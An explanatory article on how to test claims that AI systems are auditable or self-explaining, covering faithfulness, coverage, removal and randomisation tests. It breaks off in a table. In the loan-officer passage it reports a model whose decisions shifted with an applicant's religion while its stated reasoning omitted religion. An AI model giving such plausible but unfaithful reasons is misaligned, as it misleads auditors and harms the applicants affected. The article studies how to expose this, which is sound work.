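# Testing claims that an AI architecture is auditable or self-explaining by design

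## What does it mean to call an AI system auditable or self-explaining by design?

Developers call an AI system "auditable by design", "inherently interpretable" or "self-explaining" when they claim that its structure lets people see how it reaches its outputs. They usually contrast this with a post-hoc explanation, which is computed for a model that was neither designed nor trained to provide one. Such claims appear in academic papers on image classifiers and in commercial announcements. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024), an essay that the company Guide Labs revised in March 2026, presents the firm's language model Steerling-8B as auditable from the ground up.

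### From input to output

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. One that decides on loans, for example, takes as input a list of numbers, such as the applicant's income, debts and years in the current job. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, the layer turns the input x into h = f(Wx + b), where W is the table of weights, b the list of constants and f the simple function. The new list h is called a hidden state, and it is the network's representation of the application at an intermediate stage. Further layers repeat the operation.

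The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible output. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities: the probability of an output is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all outputs. If the only outputs are "approve" and "reject", and the logit for "approve" is one higher, the probability of approval is about 73 per cent. A language model works the same way, but it has many thousands of possible outputs, which are word fragments, and the network runs again for each fragment it adds to the text.

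A training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on examples. Nothing in that procedure ties a weight, or a position in a hidden state, to an idea that a person would recognise. Anyone with the file can print every weight, but a single weight has no single function. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains that the same weight can take part in many circuits, which are small parts of the network that each carry out one behaviour, and contribute differently to each.

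### Four claims in one phrase

People who call a system auditable may mean any of four things, and they often run them together.

The most modest claim is that the system keeps a record of what it did. Laws increasingly require this. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would be enough to answer a given question. Even a long log can be useless if it omits what an auditor needs. For example, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a system that logs each database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor knows that the call happened but cannot reconstruct it.

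Another claim is that outsiders can inspect the system's parts. How much they can inspect depends on the access the owner gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs, white-box access to the weights and internal calculations, and access to documents about training and deployment. White-box access allows stronger attacks on the system and closer study of its workings, but it does not make the parts intelligible, for the reason just given.

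A developer may also claim that the system gives self-explanations, which are the model's own statements of why it gave an output. Many current language models write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers call that text the chain of thought.

The most demanding claim is that an outsider can use the record, the parts or the stated reasons to find a fault. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning of an audit. Nian and colleagues, who write about AI agents (systems that take actions such as sending email), define auditability as the ability to determine from the evidence whether the system complied with a policy and, if it did not, who was responsible.

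A loan decision shows how much the fault-finding claim can differ from the other three. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as loan officers on synthetic applications. In one case, two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. Its written reasoning discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times and never cited religion as a factor. When rejecting the application, the model called the ratio an insurmountable concern; when approving it, the model said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the ratio.

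Suppose a lender runs a model with this habit, under a policy that forbids any use of religion in lending decisions. The lender logs every application and answer, gives the auditor the model's weights, and provides a paragraph of reasons with each decision. The auditor opens the rejected file and finds a high debt ratio, a statement that the ratio is too high, and a rejection. Everything in the file is accurate and consistent. The auditor can also inspect the weights, but would not know what to look for without already suspecting that religion played a part. The lender has provided the record, the parts and the reasons as promised, and the auditor has found nothing wrong.

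The fault comes to light when somebody changes the sentence and runs the model again. Researchers call such a deliberate change an intervention, and the altered application is a counterfactual: a changed version of the input that shows what the model would have done. One flipped decision is thin evidence, because a language model's answers can vary from run to run. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison over 2,500 applications. The model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. (They use "bias" for any systematic shift of this kind. Whether the shift is a fault depends on the lender's policy, which is why the example needs one.)

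This test required only black-box access, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends as the minimum that any auditor should have. It also depended on religion being proposed as a factor to test. A second language model proposed the factors after reading a sample of applications, and any factor it missed went untested. A system that is auditable in the demanding sense would have to make it easier to find the factors to test.

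### The main designs

Six kinds of design recur in claims of this sort.

- An additive self-explaining network, the subject of *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), computes its output as a sum of terms, each of them the value of a concept multiplied by a relevance score for the input at hand, and offers those terms as the explanation.
- A prototype network, such as the one that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built for images, compares parts of a picture with stored typical parts and adds up the evidence from the matches.
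- A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named variables through which the prediction has to pass: the models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) first predict the named concepts and then use only those predictions to grade osteoarthritis or identify a bird.
- A pipeline that executes its steps produces the answer by running the procedure that it shows to the user, as in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), where a recommendation is a path through a graph of skills, objections and goals.
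- A sparse network has most of its weights forced to zero during training, so that few connections remain to trace; in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) the circuits for a set of simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in comparable dense networks.
- A model with written reasoning produces a chain of thought, and its developers or users treat that text as an account of how it reached the answer.

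These designs expose different amounts of the calculation. In a concept bottleneck for X-rays, a reader can follow the step from concepts to grade, but an ordinary network still turns the image into concepts.

### Rudin's argument and Lipton's objection

Rudin makes the best-known case for building readable systems in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She objects to fitting a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. If the second model matched the first everywhere, she argues, nobody would need the first, so the second must be wrong somewhere. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and a reader who cannot tell which cases those are cannot rely on any of its explanations.

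An explanation model can match another model's outputs and still misdescribe how that model produces them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so an explanation model that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. A defendant given that explanation would be told that the prediction was based on race, even though the original model did not use race as a variable.

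Rudin argues that the commonly assumed trade-off between readability and accuracy is a myth, at least for data that come in meaningful columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin also considers a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would ban black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well.

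The argument for faithfulness is strong for the three-rule list, because the explanation is the whole model and a defendant can check it by hand. It is weaker for a deep network with one readable layer, because the reader sees only part of the calculation and must trust the rest. Rudin herself places interpretable models on a spectrum, from fully transparent models to those with light constraints on their form, and the argument is strongest at the transparent end.

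Lipton (2016) had already pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretable" can refer to several properties, which complicates any recommendation to use interpretable models. A model is simulatable if a person can step through its entire calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and operation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if its training procedure is well understood, for instance because mathematicians can prove that training settles on a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations are different, since they may convey useful information without showing how the model works.

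A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, has a well-understood training procedure, but nobody can hold one with thousands of inputs in mind. A compact neural network may be easier to step through than a very deep decision tree. Even a single weight can be misleading. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or weak immunity. He concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term and then show that the model meets the definition.

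Rudin does not really disagree, since she holds that no all-purpose definition of interpretability exists and that each field must supply its own. Lipton's objection means that we can't assume a model is readable just because it belongs to an interpretable family. Researchers now also use "simulatability" in a looser, measurable sense, to mean how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs.

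### Faithful or merely convincing

Most of this debate depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw for language technology in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The two loan rationales were plausible but unfaithful, because both left out something that changed the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a model's prediction about re-offending and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached it.

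"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and that the explanations of such a model should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Its example is attention, a mechanism by which a network assigns weights to the words of its input. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they were faithful. Rudin's position, that an interpretable model supplies its own faithful explanation, still holds for a short rule list, which a reader can verify in a minute. Larger designs need to be tested before their explanations are accepted as faithful.

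People's judgments don't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that anyone who could tell by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't settle it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve, although the highlights had no connection with the computation.

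They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Explanations usually simplify, so a determined critic will nearly always find an input on which one fails. It is more useful to establish how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs, than whether it ever fails.

### Three levels of evaluation

Usefulness doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, but it still matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists it as a separate quality called utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways of evaluating interpretability into three levels by how close each is to real use.

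Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. For the lender, that would mean having professional auditors look for actual faults in its loan system, some with the explanations and some without. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a comparison with how much an explanation written by a person would have helped. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they test what the developer is promising.

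Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. In forward simulation, participants receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and identify a change to the input that would produce a different one. In a cruder version, participants choose the better of two explanations, but their choices mainly measure plausibility.

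Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a formal stand-in for readability, such as the number of rules in a list, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. The sixteenfold reduction in circuit size is this kind of measurement because it counts connections. Only an experiment with people could establish whether the smaller circuit helps an auditor find faults sooner.

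## How can such a claim be made precise enough to fail a test?

The claim "this loan model is interpretable" is neither true nor false until somebody says what would count against it. Even if an auditor can't understand a hundred of the model's rejections, the lender can always answer that the model is interpretable in another respect or to another person.

Suppose the lender instead claims that, for every rejected application, the model lists the named concepts that raised the logit for "reject", and that switching off any one of them at the last layer lowers that logit by the listed amount, give or take 0.1. The lender also claims that the listed concepts supply at least 80 per cent of the logit, and that a loan officer can tell from a concept's name which applications it fits. The lender has then specified a question (which concepts raised the logit), the outputs concerned (rejections),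 an intervention, a permitted error, a reader and a coverage, which is the share of the prediction that the explained variables account for. A single rejection with 60 per cent coverage would refute the claim.

Researchers seldom make their claims this precise. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, had a language model answer 20 fixed questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Only 11 per cent of the papers formally defined what their explanations should achieve, while 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, so at least 45 per cent claimed to test it without giving such a definition. These figures are rough, because a human check covered only 25 of the language model's answers and agreed with 88 per cent of them. The team asks researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom, in words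 if mathematics does not suit the problem. They mainly criticise post-hoc methods, but a developer who builds explanations into a model needs the same specification.

### The five conditions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, gives one detailed specification. It starts from three questions that a user might ask about an output: which parts of the input mattered, which concepts were responsible, and which training texts the output resembles. An attribution answers one of these questions, usually with a list of scores. An attribution to training texts covers only resemblance, not whether those texts caused the output.

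They treat a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description for people that consists of a label, a sentence and some characteristic words. Their definition of "inherently interpretable" depends on a chosen attribution, a set of interventions, a set of descriptions, a tolerance and a coverage threshold. Given these choices, a model qualifies if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions.

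- **Nativeness:** the variables that receive scores are part of the computation that produces the output. A second model fitted afterwards to imitate the original does not qualify.
- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If Δℓ is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ℓ the change that the scores imply, then |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ, where ξ is the tolerance.
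- **Validity:** the interventions put the model into states for which training has prepared it. Blanking out the income on a loan application reveals little about a model that has never met an application without one, because its answer is then a guess about unfamiliar input.
- **Interpretation:** each description accurately says what its variable encodes.
- **Coverage:** the scored variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the residual, which is the part that it assigns to no explained variable.

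Madsen and colleagues call nativeness, agreement and validity "causal faithfulness", and interpretation and coverage "semantic faithfulness". They separate the two because a variable's score can be right even when its label is wrong. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Its score correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes the variable, but the label is incomplete. Information that a concept variable carries beyond what its label describes is called leakage. A lender's model could have the same defect if a sentence about religion raised the variable labelled "high debt". Each rejection would then come with an exact figure for "high debt" but no indication that religion had contributed to it.

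Madsen and colleagues stress that their definition is narrow. They describe it as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

The definition also comes from a developer and closely fits its product. Each condition corresponds to something in the company's training recipe: concept labels in the data support interpretation, the concept layer supports nativeness and agreement, and training on partly blanked text supports validity. Most of the conditions would still be useful to an auditor of any system. But the definition doesn't set the tolerance or the coverage threshold, so a developer could meet it by choosing lenient values.

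### One logit, several answers

A small calculation shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose a loan model of this kind gives "reject" a logit of 4.0, made up as follows:

4.0 = 2.0 (the concept named "high debt") + 1.4 (unnamed concepts) + 0.6 (residual)

Unnamed concepts are useful variables learned in training that nobody has labelled. If they count as explained, coverage is 3.4 / 4.0, or 85 per cent. If they don't, it is 2.0 / 4.0, or 50 per cent. The rejection therefore meets the lender's 80 per cent threshold only if unnamed concepts count, which the word "coverage" leaves unclear. Madsen and colleagues count both named and unnamed concepts in their reported measure. For a loan officer who wants to know why the application failed, 50 per cent is the more informative figure, because an unnamed concept doesn't give a reason the officer can read.

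Their formula also uses absolute values, which keeps the share between 0 and 1 when some terms are negative but can overstate the concepts' contribution. For example, another logit of 4.0 might be the sum of 6.0 from named concepts, −5.0 from unnamed ones and 3.0 from the residual. The formula gives the concepts a share of 11 / 14, or 79 per cent, even though they largely cancel each other out and add only 1.0 to the logit, while the residual adds 3.0.

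Agreement depends just as much on the intervention. In the original rejection, setting "high debt" to zero at the last layer and changing nothing else lowers the "reject" logit by exactly 2.0. If the "approve" logit is 3.0 and "high debt" adds nothing to it, the probability of rejection drops from 73 to 27 per cent.

A loan officer is more likely to ask what would have happened if the applicant had owed less. Answering that requires changing the debt figure in the application and running the whole network again, which can change all the terms. "High debt" might go to zero while the unnamed concepts fall from 1.4 to 0.9 and the residual from 0.6 to 0.5, because they carried some information about debt too. The logit then falls by 2.6, from 4.0 to 1.4, where the explanation implied a fall of 2.0. A claim with a tolerance of 0.1 passes the test when the edit is made at the last layer, but fails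 this one with an error of 0.6. The error can also run the other way, with the logit falling by less than the explanation implied, if an unnamed concept rises when "high debt" goes to zero.

The same gap appears when users try to control a model through its concepts. Madsen and colleagues steer Steerling-8B by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states of earlier layers. The remaining layers process the change before it reaches the output, so the contribution listed at the last layer does not determine the result. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) intervened on concepts in four small language models with concept layers. The interventions had the weakest average effect in the model built like Steerling, and they attribute the difference to this indirect route.

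A feature can contribute to a logit without affecting the decision, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "high debt" added 2.0 to both "approve" and "reject", switching it off would lower both by the same amount and leave the decision unchanged. The explanation would still list a contribution of exactly 2.0. A lender who claims to explain why the model rejected an applicant instead of approving them should therefore report contributions to the difference between the two logits.

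### What algebra guarantees

The exact fall of 2.0 is a guarantee that needs no experiment. In the Guide Labs design, the hidden state h just before the output is a sum of three lists of numbers: k from the named concepts, u from the unnamed ones and ε for the residual. The last layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. For an output y with weights W<sub>y</sub>, therefore,

ℓ<sub>y</sub> = h·W<sub>y</sub> = k·W<sub>y</sub> + u·W<sub>y</sub> + ε·W<sub>y</sub>

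Each product is one term of the logit, and k·W<sub>y</sub> splits further into a term for every named concept. The equation holds for every input, including untested ones, so an auditor only has to check that the software implements it. Nativeness and agreement under last-layer edits both follow from the equation, with a tolerance of zero.

Such a guarantee is easy to obtain, however. Madsen and colleagues calculate the residual as ε = h − k − u, which is whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts add up to h for any choice of concepts. A developer could attach labels to random lists of numbers and still publish an exact sum. The result of an edit also depends on keeping the residual fixed. If the software recalculated ε after somebody set "high debt" to zero, the residual would absorb the change and the logit would stay at 4.0.

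Madsen and colleagues warn that if the residual takes over most of the prediction, the decomposition becomes "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To prevent this, they add penalties during training that push predictions out of the residual and keep the concept variables close to their labels. The penalties don't guarantee either result, so coverage has to be measured on data that the model did not see in training, and interpretation has to be tested by checking descriptions of the variables against what they respond to.

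Validity can be checked partly from the training procedure, which shows whether the model saw blanked-out words, but tests are needed to show whether it learned to treat a blank as missing information. Agreement also has to be measured when the intervention is not at the last layer. For input words, Madsen and colleagues define the score as the change in the logit when a blank replaces the word. In practice they use Integrated Gradients, which averages the logit's sensitivity along a path from the blank to the actual word. Experiments have to determine whether those averages match the effect of actually removing the word.

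Barbiero and colleagues make the same distinction between properties that a developer builds into an architecture, which hold for every input, and properties that training merely encourages. They compare several dozen methods and find none whose architecture ensures that a concept has the same meaning in the model as it does for the user. Designers assume this agreement, train for it, or repair it afterwards. The algebra can show that the variable called "high debt" adds 2.0 to the logit, but not that the variable measures debt.

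### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Researchers were calling for falsifiable claims before the current systems existed. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, citing as examples heat maps that highlight parts of an image and the study of single neurons. They urged researchers to use intuitions as a starting point for hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

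Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a claim about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the same mechanism turns up across runs and survives small disturbances. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do under conditions that nobody has yet tested.

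They consider falsifiability and reproducibility necessary but insufficient, and their example shows why. A system translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a gender, and in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Researchers find a neuron that makes the system choose the masculine article. It may detect doctors, in which case the system infers gender from a profession, or it may detect men, in which case there is no such bias. Both readings fit every sentence in the data, so repeating the experiment on that data can't tell them apart. That requires new sentences, such as one about a male nurse.

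Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three standards and find that none meets them all. They judge concept bottlenecks falsifiable, perhaps reproducible and not predictive, based on their reading of the literature rather than new experiments. The Guide Labs paper cites the concept bottleneck as an example of inherent interpretability with exact agreement. The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different predictions. An auditor can use a concept bottleneck to calculate how a given edit to a concept will change the output, but not to predict which kinds of application the model will get wrong next year. A buyer who hears only that the system is "interpretable" cannot know which kind of prediction the seller means.

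Stating the tolerance after seeing the results would defeat the purpose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state at a minimum what results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation in advance, in public or with a credible third party. Under the same rule, the lender would commit to the 0.1 and the 80 per cent before anyone ran the test.

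### Too strict, or not strict enough?

The five conditions set no limit on length. A model could satisfy all of them with an explanation that runs to thousands of concepts, each accurately named and exactly scored, which no loan officer could read. Barbiero and colleagues object to this kind of omission. Their own definition starts from a reader with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and has three requirements. Each concept must mean the same thing to the reader as it does in the model, the concepts must fully determine the output, and the model must combine them in ways the reader can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement even if every condition is clear. When Barbiero and colleagues examined Steerling-8B's named concepts, they found that its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, which they still consider too many for a person to inspect.

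In another respect, their definition is harder to meet than Guide Labs'. It requires that fixing the concepts fixes the output, which rules out any unexplained residual, whereas Guide Labs permits one as long as coverage stays above the threshold. The stricter rule made prediction much worse when Barbiero and colleagues trained a small language model to predict text from named concepts alone. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word fragment, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. Most of that gap disappeared in designs that kept a residual.

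Definitions can also require the wrong kind of precision. Developers commonly train concept variables to match human annotators' scores. Barbiero and colleagues argue that this is too strict and harms performance when the annotations are noisy or incomplete. They would require only that the variable move in the right direction. For example, "high debt" should rise by some amount if an applicant's debts grow, but the amount doesn't matter. They accept that other starting assumptions would produce other definitions, just as different postulates produce different geometries.

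Faithfulness may be the wrong standard for some readers. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular answer, and who may not need a faithful account of the computation. A faithful explanation can also be useless. For example, an applicant who learns that the model would have approved a younger person can't act on that counterfactual, even though it is correct.

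Some researchers would object to putting definitions first. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe three reasons for the objection: many existing methods are broken, so a theory built on them would be wasted; practitioners need help now; and in deep learning, methods that worked came well before any theory of why. They reply that rising accuracy on shared benchmarks gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, which explainability lacks. The objection has some force against imposing one definition on a whole field, but much less against asking a developer to define its own claim, since the developer chose the word "interpretable" and is best placed to say what it meant.

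## How do you test whether an explanation matches the computation?

Once a developer has said what an explanation should predict, an auditor can change something and check whether the prediction holds. Most of these tests are for explanations that point to parts of the input, such as highlighted words or a heat map over a photograph, because an auditor can remove those parts and run the model again.

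### Removing the highlighted words

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines what became the standard pair of removal scores for text classifiers. Its benchmark has seven datasets, including film reviews and articles on medical trials, in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. The model under test highlights its own passages, and their overlap with the human markings measures plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues measure faithfulness by changing the text, without using the human markings.

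Suppose a loan model reads a written application, gives "reject" a probability of 0.90 and highlights the sentences about debts. An auditor deletes those sentences, runs the model again and gets 0.35. The drop is the comprehensiveness of the highlight:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlight) = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

The auditor then gives the model the highlighted sentences alone and gets 0.80. The drop from the whole text to the highlight is its sufficiency:

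sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlight alone) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

The names are a little confusing, because a good highlight scores high on comprehensiveness but low on sufficiency. Removing the highlight should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only the highlight should change it very little.

The two scores can disagree even when the explanation is right. If the application mentions the same debts twice and the model highlights one mention, deleting that mention may not change the output, because the other remains. Comprehensiveness is then close to zero even though the model used the highlighted sentence. A good sufficiency score would show that the highlight was one adequate reason among several.

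Deleting any words can lower the model's probability, so a comprehensiveness of 0.55 has to be compared with the score for deleting the same number of words at random. If random deletion lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.45, it scores 0.45, and the highlight beats chance by only 0.10. In that case, most of the 0.55 drop came from damaging the text rather than from removing those particular words. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that their scores are the best available, and they call measuring faithfulness an open question.

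Some architectures guarantee part of the match between explanation and computation. In one design, a first network selects a snippet of the text and a second makes the prediction from that snippet alone, so no word outside the snippet can reach the second network directly. DeYoung and colleagues count such explanations as faithful by construction. But the guarantee covers only the second network, because the first is an ordinary network that chooses the snippet after reading the whole text.

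### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

Deleting words at random can do so much damage because the remaining text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's answer can then change even if the deleted words didn't matter.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this effect on photographs. Their image classifier got 76.68 per cent of intact photographs right. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the useful information had survived but the original network couldn't use it.

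The researchers' remedy is to remove pixels and retrain the network. An explanation method ranks the pixels in every image by importance, and the researchers replace the highest-ranked ones, in shares from 10 to 90 per cent, in both the training and test images. They train five new networks on each altered set and compare their accuracy with that of networks trained on images with randomly chosen pixels replaced. If the method has found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall faster than with random replacement.

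The basic methods tested did no better than random. These included gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel, and Integrated Gradients, an averaged version that Guide Labs uses for input words. Two methods that combine 15 noisy copies of a basic explanation did far better than random, but another way of combining the copies did worse than a single copy.

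Hooker and colleagues also built a small dataset in which only 4 of 16 features carried information, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless features as the most important. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they had removed all the useless features, 75 per cent of the total, and began removing the informative ones.

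The drawback of retraining for an auditor is that the new networks are not the model under audit. Suppose a lender's model relies on the applicant's postcode, and an explanation correctly identifies it. A network retrained without postcodes may learn to get the same information from income and employer, so its accuracy may hardly change. The faithful explanation would then score poorly on the test.

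Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed heat maps without using the model or the data. This processing cannot add information about how the model decides, yet the processed maps often scored better. The test favoured blurry maps, so a better score is not enough to show that a map contains more information about how the model decides.

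Another remedy is to train the model on masked inputs, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. Researchers can do this after the original training by fine-tuning a copy, but then they are again testing a different model from the one in use. If the original training already includes partly masked text, as it does at Guide Labs, an auditor can test the deployed model itself.

### How the replacement changes the result

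Even in a very simple model, which feature matters most can depend on how an auditor removes or disturbs the features. Suppose a rejection score is 0.1 × debt in thousands + 1 × missed payments, and an applicant owes 30 thousand and has missed one payment. Setting the debt to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting the missed payments to zero lowers it by 1, so debt matters more by this test. If the auditor instead adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each number, the score changes by an average of 0.05 for debt and 0.5 for missed payments, so missed payments matter more. Both results are correct, because zeroing a feature measures its weight times its value, while adding a random amount measures the weight alone.

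Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models, showing that zeroing favours one group of explanation methods and added noise favours another. They also ranked more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking changed with the replacement. Replacements that removed information well tended to produce unfamiliar, unrealistic images. The paper introduces a replacement that improves this trade-off, but developers who are free to choose the replacement can still pick one that favours their own method.

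Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, looked for the same problem in language models and included the comparison with chance in their test. They used either attention weights or gradients to explain the predictions of seven models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. For each explanation, they kept only the 20 per cent of words it ranked highest and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They then repeated the measurement with 50 random sets of the same number of words. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so 50 per cent is chance.

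The remaining words were deleted in one version of the test and replaced with words from other texts in the other. For one sentence from a film review, an explanation that picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive" had a win rate of 92 per cent with deletion and 68 per cent with substitution.

The largest gap came from Meta's Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention explanations had a win rate of 86.4 per cent with deletion and 42.6 per cent with substitution, a difference of 44 percentage points. An auditor who used only deletion would have called the explanations clearly faithful, while one who used only substitution would have called them worse than random. On short texts, however, the median difference was only 1.7 points, and in 5 of 28 comparisons the choice of operation moved the win rate across 55 per cent, the threshold Basu and Chakraborty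 use for positive evidence. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the win rates were 77.3 and 77.5 per cent, and their agreement is much better evidence of faithfulness than either figure alone.

With deletion, explanations did worse than random words (a win rate below 50 per cent) in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method. Most of these were gradient explanations, some of which gave the top score to the word "a" rather than to an adjective. Several of the 18 win rates were between 47 and 50 per cent and could be due to chance, but the lowest, 29.5 per cent, is hard to attribute to chance.

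Basu and Chakraborty also compared the win rates with human highlights for three of the models. They found no correlation, in a sample large enough to detect all but a weak one. They therefore found no sign that explanations were more likely to be faithful when they chose the words a person would choose.

### Randomising the model

A heat map that simply traces the edges in a photograph will outline a dog very nicely, whichever model it claims to explain.

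*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test of whether an explanation depends on the model's trained weights. The auditor computes the explanation, replaces the trained weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. If it hardly changes, it can't contain much information about the trained weights. For the simple model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂), so it must change when the weights do. In a deep network, the auditor can randomise all the layers at once, one after another, or only a single layer.

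In a companion check, the auditor trains another model on the same inputs but shuffles the labels, so there is no real connection between image and answer to learn. The auditor then compares the two models' maps. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods were independent of both the weights and the training data. One was guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way.

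*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later complicated that verdict by using pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this time, because it highlighted the relevant object in the trained models and gave a visibly different map for a random model. The outcome depends on the task as well as the method, so an auditor should run the check on the kind of data the system will handle.

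Passing a weight-randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation matches the computation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier built to show how much each patch of a picture contributes. Its maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the weights, and they took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because a program that computed the correct map and then turned it upside down would also produce different maps when the weights changed, and so would pass just as easily.

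### Testing the label on an internal unit

Concept-based systems need another kind of test because their explanations refer to labeled internal variables. If a variable is labeled "high debt", an auditor would test whether it is active on applications with high debt and inactive on others.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how easily a score can go wrong here. A hypothetical unit is active on pets, and there are six test pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table gives scores for four possible labels for the unit.

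| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
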